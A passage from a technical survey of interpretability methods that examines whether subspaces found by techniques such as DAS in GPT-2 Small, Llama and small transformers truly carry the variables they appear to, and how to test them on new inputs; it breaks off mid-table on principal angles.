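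Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the three hidden units. h₁ is a copy of x, but its output weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output. h₂ has the largest output weight but is always zero. The output therefore depends on x only through h₃.

### Two directions with identical results

Makelov and colleagues calculated what a swap does in this network, and the same arithmetic applies to retention and removal. Suppose the inputs average zero, so the reference activation is (0, 0, 0). The table compares the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), with the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Each cell gives the activation after the intervention and the resulting output.

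| Intervention | Along h₃ | Along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | (0, 0, x), output x | (x/2, x/2, 0), output x |
| Remove | (x, 0, 0), output 0 | (x/2, −x/2, x), output 0 |
| Swap from input x′ | (x, 0, x′), output x′ | ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), output x′ |

The outputs are the same in every row, so the diagonal would count as both sufficient and necessary. If the inputs have a different mean, both directions still give x after retention and the mean after removal.

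The diagonal passes because h₁ varies with the input and h₂ has a large output weight. Retention splits h₁'s value equally between h₁ and h₂. The half in h₁ has no effect, and h₂'s output weight of 2 doubles the other half back to x. Removal sets h₂ to −x/2, which contributes −x to the output and cancels the x that h₃ still contributes.

Holding h₁ at zero before projecting distinguishes the two directions. The published example does not include this control, but the results follow from the same weights. The intact network still returns x, because its output does not depend on h₁, and the activation to project is now (0, 0, x). Retaining only h₃ returns x, and removing it returns 0. This activation has no component along the diagonal, so retaining only the diagonal returns 0 and removing it returns x.

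### Disconnected and dormant directions

In Makelov and colleagues' terms, h₁ is causally disconnected and h₂ is dormant. A direction is causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output. A direction is dormant if swapping its value between ordinary inputs barely changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change the output substantially.

Neither kind of direction can pass a swap test alone. A swap along a disconnected direction changes nothing that later layers read, and a swap along a dormant direction replaces a value with nearly the same value. A mixture of the two can pass, because the disconnected part differs between the inputs and the dormant part affects the output. If the mixture lies at an angle α from the disconnected direction, the swap moves the activation along the dormant direction by

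cos α sin α × (difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction).

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the difference. A search that rewards large changes in the output will therefore favour an equal mixture.

Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) in transformers contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values, and its output matrix maps them to the 768 values it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on later computation. Some directions in these dimensions will still vary with the information the MLP receives from the residual stream. The output matrix can write along any residual-stream direction, so some hidden direction would produce the right signal if it were active. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect that almost any MLP between two components that communicate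 through the residual stream will contain a mixture of these two kinds of direction that passes the tests, whether or not the MLP takes part in the communication.

### A direction in GPT-2 Small

They tested this on passages such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 Small finds that name. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

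The team used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the activation's component along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap makes the model give the wrong name. The test prompts used names, places and wording absent from the training prompts.

| What the swap replaces | Interchange accuracy | Decrease in logit difference |
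|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | 0.0% | −8% |
| Trained MLP direction | 4.2% | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 54.8% | 123.6% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 74.8% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 63.1% | 127.5% |

The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the logit difference after the swap to the logit difference before it. Zero means no change, and values above 100 per cent mean that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) define the measure this way in the text, but describe 100 per cent as no change in the table's caption. The caption is wrong, because swapping only the unread part of the MLP direction cannot affect the output, and that swap scores 0 per cent. The caption in the full version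 agrees with the formula.

The intact model's logit difference averages about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A decrease of 46.7 per cent brings it to about 1.8, or 6 to 1. The trained MLP direction therefore has a real effect on the model's confidence, but most of that effect disappears without the unread part. Swapping the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. If the MLP normally carried the signal, this swap should have transferred it.

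The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. After layer 8, later components together read every direction in the residual stream, so the team substituted the 192 dimensions read by three name-copying heads for the relevant subspace. The trained direction had 91 per cent of its length there, compared with about 50 per cent for a random direction. Among the earlier attention heads, only the four known to supply the signal wrote different amounts along the trained direction for the two name orders. However, swapping this single direction changed more answers than swapping the entire residual stream. The rest of the activation presumably counteracts its effect, so even this direction doesn't transfer the signal exactly as an ordinary run would.

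Two further experiments make it less likely that the MLP held the signal in a form the first tests missed. In one, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, swapped activations along it, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. In the other, they trained a subspace of 100 directions in the real MLP, and swapping activations along it changed 13 per cent of answers. When they split each direction into its read and unread parts and swapped along all 200, only 2 per cent changed. The same split in the residual stream lowered the share of changed answers only from 89 to 86 per cent.

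The expansion test has a simple version in the toy network. Swapping both h₁ and h₂, which includes everything in the diagonal, gives (x′, 0, x). The output stays at x because the swap copies the other input's zero into h₂. A swap that stops working when it covers more of the same component is therefore a warning sign.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree with most of the measurements but interpret them differently. In their own run of the name task, the residual-stream direction reached about 70 per cent accuracy and the MLP direction about 4 per cent. GPT-2 Small gets more than 90 per cent of the original prompts right. They regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, and so see no successful result that could be misread.

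They also object to the logit-difference measure. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50 per cent, although the answer stays the same and the probabilities barely move. The criticism is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2 Small, where the odds favour the right name by 27 to 1 before the swap. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer.

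Wu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the test that discards the unread part of a direction. They applied the test to h₃, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so (0, −0.4, 0.8) is also an unread direction, because 2 × −0.4 + 0.8 = 0. h₃ therefore splits into this unread part and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, swapping along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but using only the read part changes it to 1.8, or 20 per cent of the way. By this test, h₃ would be as suspect as the MLP direction.

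The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving the read part shorter than length 1. A swap along a direction needs a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect of h₃ and the output becomes 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make h₃ look even worse. The diagonal also passes the rescaled test, so that test isn't useful here either. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The objection therefore holds in a different form, because neither version of the test picks out h₃ when applied to all three units together.

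The test does work if h₁ and h₂ belong to an MLP and h₃ is the residual stream that bypasses it. Within the MLP, h₁ is the only unread direction. Removing it from the diagonal leaves h₂, and a swap along h₂ has no effect because h₂ is zero on every input. Makelov and colleagues used the test this way in GPT-2 Small. The control that holds h₁ at zero also depends on separating the MLP from the residual stream. If it held the whole unread plane constant instead, retention would return x/5 for h₃ and 2x/5 for the diagonal.

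The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a network's components are the right units for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that the diagonal becomes the unit that carries the signal, while the other two units become disconnected and dormant. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either set of axes. In a transformer, an equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden values with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate. Makelov and colleagues consider this a less natural description because attention heads and MLPs often do different jobs.

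Wu and colleagues would not call the effect an illusion even if it were large. They argue that activations normally vary along directions that don't affect the output, and that a direction combining such variation with an effect on the output reflects how the network represents information. This is reasonable if the claim is only that swapping along the direction controls the answer. It doesn't support the claim that the MLP passes on the name order in an ordinary run, and the whole-MLP swap is evidence against that.

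The evidence from factual recall is weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The directions often worked, and removing their unread parts stopped them from working. But they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to force one particular answer, and many directions could probably do that.

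Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and adding tests of the network's internal workings. The residual stream is safer because every earlier contribution at a token position passes through it, so no copy of the signal can bypass the intervention at that position. But the toy network's hidden layer is also a complete bottleneck, and the diagonal still passes the tests there. Even if a residual-stream subspace, such as the one in the logic study, passes both the retention and removal tests, the network may not ordinarily use those exact directions. It would help to know which earlier components write to them and which later ones read from them.

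### Activations that no input would produce

The diagonal passes by giving h₂ a value it never has on an ordinary input, which makes the activation off-distribution. Such activations are common. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS. It measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the gap was larger than between two samples of ordinary activations.

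Even a swap between two inputs of the same class can produce an activation outside the ordinary range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

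Leaving the ordinary range can be harmless. If the change lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore, the output is the same as without it. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusual size doesn't matter either. The danger is that the new activation switches on a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which the activation (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

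u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network outputs A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two possible activations. The intervention shifts each B activation by the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
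| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B activations now give the answer A, as a researcher would expect if the added vector represented the difference between the classes. But the first activation does so only through u₃, which is zero on every ordinary input, and a researcher who looked only at the output couldn't tell.

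The side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a further input can push the network towards a third answer, C. After the intervention on the first B activation, the network answers C once this input exceeds 0.75, whereas with ordinary activations the input must exceed 1.25. An experiment that kept the input below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

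Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the DAS training loss. For each swap, they average ordinary activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce. The penalty grows with the distance between this average and the swapped activation. On the Alpaca price task described earlier, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

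They also tried a version of the penalty without the usual loss, on a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 0.99 with either loss. When they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another, alignments with larger distances in training transferred less well, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in transfer accuracy. This is evidence that the distance is worth measuring, although the task was very simple.

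The three-unit example shows a weakness of the penalty. The average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network answers B. An activation can therefore equal the average of a class without the network treating it as a member of that class. The penalty also reduces harmless and harmful departures alike. A more direct check, which Grant and colleagues also suggest, is to look for later units that become active after the intervention but never on ordinary inputs.

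This check is especially important for retention at low rank, because it replaces nearly all of the activation. The resulting activation may be far from any ordinary one even if the output is right.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Some features lie along curves, so one might want a more flexible map than the rotation in DAS. One would convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this freedom can make a perfect score meaningless. They prove that, with no limit on the map, one can align any network with any algorithm for the task under five assumptions:

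- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After the swap, it can produce an activation that makes the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm itself, and the network only converts that activation into an output.

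Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps in practice, using the equality task from the original DAS study. They replaced the rotation with a neural network that can bend activation space but can always be reversed exactly. IIA for the equality relations again fell sharply by the third layer with a rotation, but was nearly perfect at every layer with the flexible map. The apparent loss of these variables with depth therefore applies only to linear subspaces.

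The flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where guessing gives about 50. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on the name-completion task, using Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters and the order of the names as the hypothesised variable. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task and the two smallest fail it even after training.

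Linear maps gave more informative results. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A flexible map with eight layers had almost perfect IIA throughout, even before training, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so this map may also have learned part of the task.

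The flexible maps also generalised poorly, with low IIA when the test prompts used names that did not appear in training. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and that map may be just a lookup table for known inputs. A map that works on new names at least captures something more general.

These results suggest two controls for any trained alignment. One is to train the same kind of map, with the same data and rank, on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The other is to test on inputs with new content as well as new wording. If the claim concerns one component, the researcher should also randomise that component alone, because a fully random network is not always a strict enough control. In GPT-2 Small, a direction in a random MLP affected the answer because the trained layers around it supplied the information.

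A low score does not rule out a hypothesis either. In the equality task, the hypothesis that the network stores the first object still scored near 50 per cent with the flexible map. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the object's identity but the map was too small to use it. Reporting scores for several map sizes helps show how much a result depends on map size.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

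Even without flexible maps, many incompatible explanations can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that still compute XOR after everything else is deleted. This resembles a retention test that replaces everything else with zeros. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then assigned a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a circuit, and counted the assignments that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

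Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps when their activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm, so an IIA of 1 didn't identify the algorithm or its location.

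Some of these explanations may be true at the same time. A network can hold the same intermediate value in several places, as in the earlier example with two copies, and it can compute quantities that appear in more than one algorithm. XOR is also an unusually weak test, because it has only four distinct inputs apart from noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, but not significantly after that.

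As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A perfect score is therefore no reason to assume that an explanation is the only one. These networks are all small, though, and nobody can run the same count on a language model, so the results don't show how many explanations a typical subspace study leaves open.

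Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't fully solve this. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one candidate, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part of the network an explanation leaves out, or combining several kinds of evidence. Removal tests and swaps of whole components help because they measure what the rest of the network contributes.

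Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the output can use any explanation that does so reliably, and they interpret the dispute over GPT-2 Small partly in this way. In the toy network, the diagonal predicts and controls the output as well as h₃ does. But if something disturbs h₁, a monitor that reads the diagonal will report a change that never reaches the output, whereas one that reads h₃ will stay correct. To choose between explanations with equal scores, a researcher has to find an intervention for which they predict different outputs, such as holding h₁ at zero before retaining each direction.

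## Whether the subspace still works on new inputs

A subspace can reproduce a network's behaviour on one set of inputs and fail on another, even if the network handles both equally well. This limits how well researchers can use the subspace to predict what the network will do on inputs they haven't tested.

Suppose a layer's activation is (a, b), and the network answers "yes" if a + b is positive and "no" otherwise. In the data used to fit the subspace, a is 1 or −1 and b is always 0. PCA picks the first axis because b doesn't vary, and keeping only that axis reproduces every output. On new inputs, b can be 2 or −2. For (1, −2), a + b is −1, so the network answers "no", but keeping only the first axis gives (1, 0) and the answer "yes". The sign of b decides every answer on these inputs, so if a and b are independent, the answers from the first axis alone match the network's only half the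 time.

Training the subspace on KL divergence doesn't solve this. The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, also reproduces every output on the fitting data, because retaining it turns (a, 0) into (a/2, a/2), which has the same sum. On new inputs the diagonal preserves a + b, so the output is always correct. Both directions have a training loss of zero, and only inputs on which b varies can distinguish them.

The reference activation can also cause a failure. If b equals 2 on every new input, retaining only the first axis resets b to its old mean of 0, which changes the answer whenever a is −1. Recomputing the mean on the new inputs fixes every answer without changing the direction.

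### Bracket languages

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of failure in small transformers trained to predict the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets. The training strings had 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. Each model had two layers, one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional activations. The test counted only predictions of closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their opening brackets.

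To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. In the string ( [ { } ] the nesting depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The current depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round. The trained models appeared to work roughly this way. The first layer computed the depth at each position, and the second layer's attention head searched for an opening bracket at a matching depth.

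An attention head does this by computing a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more information the head takes from that key's position. Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, computed their singular vectors, and projected all keys and queries onto the top few before the head compared them. This restricts the network less than keeping only a subspace of the residual stream, because the rest of the network stays intact.

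The simplified model, using four of the 32 dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Grouping the keys and queries into clusters and replacing each with its cluster's centre produced a similar gap.

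There are so many possible patterns that almost any fresh string from the training distribution has a new one, so the subspace's failure on new patterns can't be explained by their lying outside that distribution. Friedman and colleagues report that results on such fresh strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. The strings with familiar patterns were all 30 symbols or shorter, and much of the gap may come from how easy they were. The fitting data already included long and varied strings, so the method must have dropped directions that the network used but that accounted for little variance, as happened to the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' earlier experiment.

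On strings of up to 32 symbols with new patterns, the simplified head usually attended too far back, and its error was typically an even number of positions. One of the leading components separated odd depths from even ones. In the example above, the round and curly brackets open at depths 1 and 3, so a head that could distinguish only odd depths from even ones could confuse them. The few retained directions preserved a coarse version of depth but lost some of the detail needed to pick out one bracket among several.

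A harder test used brackets nested more than 10 levels deep, on which the original models were about 75 per cent accurate. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. At shallower depths the two models made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low, but their mistakes diverged beyond depth 10. Plots of the keys and queries suggest that the model may represent greater depths partly along directions that hardly vary on shallow strings. If so, the failure would come from the fitting data, as in the two-coordinate example.

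### A simplification that beats the original

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on data. They made the second layer's head put all its attention on the position with the highest score, instead of spreading it over several. The simplified model matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the correct bracket its highest score but still took in enough information from other positions to answer wrongly.

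Accuracy alone would make this simplification look successful, although it predicts that the original model will succeed on inputs where the original fails. Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many items. If one is right on 75 per cent of items and the other on 78 per cent, they could agree on as few as 53 per cent or as many as 97 per cent.

### Computer code

The same study tested slightly larger models, with four layers of four attention heads each, trained only on Java functions to predict the next character. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, considering only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every rank tested. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions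 with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because brackets in real code can often be guessed from the surrounding text.

The gap was largest for predictions that depend on a specific earlier item, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. Simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what followed it. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, probably because nearby characters are enough to predict them.

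Existing directions can still work for some new inputs. In a further experiment, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. Simplified heads worked as well on combinations using the verb "jump", which the models had seen only on its own in training, as on familiar combinations. Earlier research had found that models that generalise well represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would also work for "jump". Longer sequences produced a small but consistent gap.

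All these models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They warn that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger failures.

### Evidence from larger models

Results from larger models are more encouraging, although the studies addressed somewhat different questions. In the Alpaca price task, Wu and colleagues trained a subspace for the lower-limit check on prompts with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then swapped it on prompts with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.94 on the original limits and 0.95 on the new ones. For the subspaces that held both checks, the best IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Alpaca's accuracy was 0.84 in both cases.

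With the new answer words, however, IIA fell at the last token in the top few layers, where a subspace may hold part of the answer word as well as the result of the checks. The new prompts also helped show that one result was due to chance. In a randomly initialised model of the same size, training found subspaces with an IIA of up to 0.69, about the score from always giving the most frequent answer, but IIA fell to zero on all the changed prompts.

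In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used trained subspaces to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a new prompt correctly. They copied the subspace's contents from the new prompt into several prompts that the model was known to answer correctly, then checked whether the outputs changed as the hypothesised algorithm predicted. If they did, the model had probably computed the relevant variable correctly, so its answer to the new prompt was likely to be right.

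They scored these predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the price task, a probe at the last prompt token scored 0.96 on familiar prompts but 0.63 when the currency format changed. The swapping method fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. When the name-completion task used names from another language, the probe scored 0.61 and the swapping method almost 1. Swapping was the best method in eight of ten such comparisons. One exception involved longer prompts, where the probability the model gave to its own answer scored 0.93 and swapping scored 0.86.

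These results are consistent with the ones from small models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the rest of the activation still came from a new prompt, so later layers could use directions missing from the subspace. In Huang and colleagues' method, the rest came from a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly. Retention sets everything outside the subspace to the reference activation, which makes it a harder test on new inputs. Predicting that an answer will be wrong is also different from reproducing the wrong answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic study is closer to Friedman and colleagues' test because it used retention. Their subspaces worked on three unseen phrasings and on invented words without much loss, but those prompts were no harder than the training prompts.

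### A failed search for the carry digit

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, published in November 2026, reports a more recent, negative result. It used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in Olmo-3-7B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and compared a version of the model trained on example answers with a later version also trained with reinforcement learning.

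For example, in 2312 + 1323 = 3635, the units column produces 5 and no carry. In 4127 + 1438 = 5565, it also produces 5 but carries 1. A successful swap of only the carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 3645. No other digit should change, so a swap fails if it disrupts the calculation or copies the other problem's answer.

The search used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing among layers, positions and random seeds, and 64 for the final test:

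| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer, selection pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer, final test pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Other digits unchanged, final test pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The final scores are one and eight successes in 64 attempts. The selection pairs, which were built the same way as the training pairs, scored about as badly, so these results don't show that the subspace works on familiar inputs but fails on unfamiliar ones. Either training never found a rotation that transferred the carry, or it found one that fitted only the 1,024 training pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs would distinguish these possibilities.

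The dimension counts don't show that the carry takes up half the activation either. The training loss doesn't penalise the subspace's size, and the swaps failed, so a boundary near the middle may reflect the optimisation more than the carry.

The model may have no compact carry variable. It might instead recompute the carry from the digits whenever it needs it, spread the information over several tokens, or represent it along a curve. Other experiments in the study are consistent with these possibilities but do not establish any of them. At the end of the prompt, probes identified the incoming carry with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Pushing activations along a probe's direction had no clear effect on the answer. Replacing the entire activation at eight consecutive tokens never produced the predicted answer in 64 controlled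 problems.

The last experiment is the strongest evidence against an easily transferable carry, because it didn't depend on training a subspace. But it was done at layer 27, so it doesn't show whether a carry was available at layer 7, where the search for a subspace failed. Swapping the whole activation at layer 7 would help, as would checking that the training procedure can find a variable already known to be there. The study gives good reason to doubt that these particular subspaces carry the digit, but it is only weak evidence that no compact subspace does.

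### How far truth directions transfer

A similar problem with new inputs arises in research on "truth directions", which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained linear probes to find these directions at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

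In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near zero. A direction that encoded only whether the city and country match would behave this way, because "not" reverses the truth of the statement without changing the match. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement. Testing only on the original kind would not have revealed this difference between layers.

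Transfer was also poor on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Statements about two cities can be checked by comparing two facts, without real counting. Probes trained on sums with two operations likewise scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the new truth direction almost perpendicular to the old one.

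These results concern decoding more than reproduction, since Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers. A probe can fail on new inputs because it relied on a correlated feature, while the model still uses a different direction that transfers well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a similar weakness in probes that detect made-up answers, which performed close to chance outside their training data. Huang and colleagues' comparison suggests that directions chosen for their effect on the output are often more reliable, but they still need their own tests on new inputs.

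### Designing the test

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing interpretations on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For a subspace, this means changing something that shouldn't matter if the claim is right. The most useful changes depend on the task, but five are widely applicable:

| Change | Example | What a failure might mean |
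|---|---|---|
| Wording | Replace "if" with "whenever", or negate a statement | The subspace depends on a phrase or sentence form |
| Vocabulary | Use invented words, new names or another language | It depends on particular words |
| Length | Put irrelevant text before the question | It depends on position, or can't select among many items |
| Difficulty | Nest brackets more deeply or add a reasoning step | Harder inputs need directions that the fitting data hardly used |
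| Answer format | Ask for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" | It holds the output token, not the judgement behind it |

It is best to change one of these at a time. In the bracket experiment, the familiar patterns were also much shorter than most training strings, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the new patterns. A separate test can then combine several changes.

A researcher could run the test as follows:

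1. Choose the changes before searching for the subspace, and hold out whole families of prompts. If "whenever" is a test phrasing, no prompt with that phrasing should help choose the directions, layer or rank.
2. Run the intact network on every test family. A drop in its accuracy is not a failure of the subspace, but it means that the subspace now has mistakes to reproduce.
3. Retain the original subspace with the original reference activation, and measure both agreement with the intact network and KL divergence. Report agreement separately for items the network answered correctly and incorrectly.
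4. Measure the same scores for random subspaces of equal rank and for a constant answer, which earns high agreement if the network answers most of the new prompts the same way.
5. If agreement falls, recompute the reference activation on separate prompts from the new family. If that doesn't help, keep the original directions and train a few more on those prompts, then test the larger subspace on prompts that neither step used.

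The last step helps explain a failure. If a new mean restores agreement, the directions were adequate. If a few extra directions restore it, the original subspace probably omitted some that matter for the new inputs. Testing the repaired subspace then requires a new set of families, because the failed family is now part of the fitting data.

Researchers should report scores for each family, since an average could hide a failure as complete as the reversed scores on negated statements. Testing hundreds of prompts in each of three held-out phrasings gives a precise estimate for those phrasings, but covers only three examples of how the wording could change.

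The final claim should state the range of inputs on which the subspace worked. For the bracket models, the claim could be that four dimensions of the second layer's keys and queries nearly reproduce the original predictions on strings of up to 30 symbols with familiar patterns, but not on longer strings, new patterns or deeper nesting. For a language model, the range should also include the wording of the instruction and the permitted answers, since changing either can alter which directions the behaviour depends on.

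## Comparing subspaces and comparing methods

Searches on the same network that differ in method, random seed or prompts rarely return exactly the same subspace. To judge whether two searches found the same thing, a researcher can measure the angles between the subspaces, or keep or swap each subspace and compare how the network behaves, but these two comparisons can disagree.

### Principal angles

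Let A and B be matrices whose orthonormal columns span two subspaces, of dimensions p and q, in a d-dimensional activation space. The entries of AᵀB are the dot products of each column of A with each column of B. Rotating the columns within either subspace changes these dot products but not the singular values of AᵀB, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. There are k angles, where k is the smaller of p and q.

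For example, let A span the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and let B span the first axis and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both planes contain the first axis, so the first singular value is 1 and the first angle is 0 degrees. The second singular value is 0.6, which gives an angle of about 53 degrees.

Researchers summarise the angles in several ways:

| Score | Formula | In the example | Identical subspaces | Two random rank-16 subspaces, d = 4,096 |
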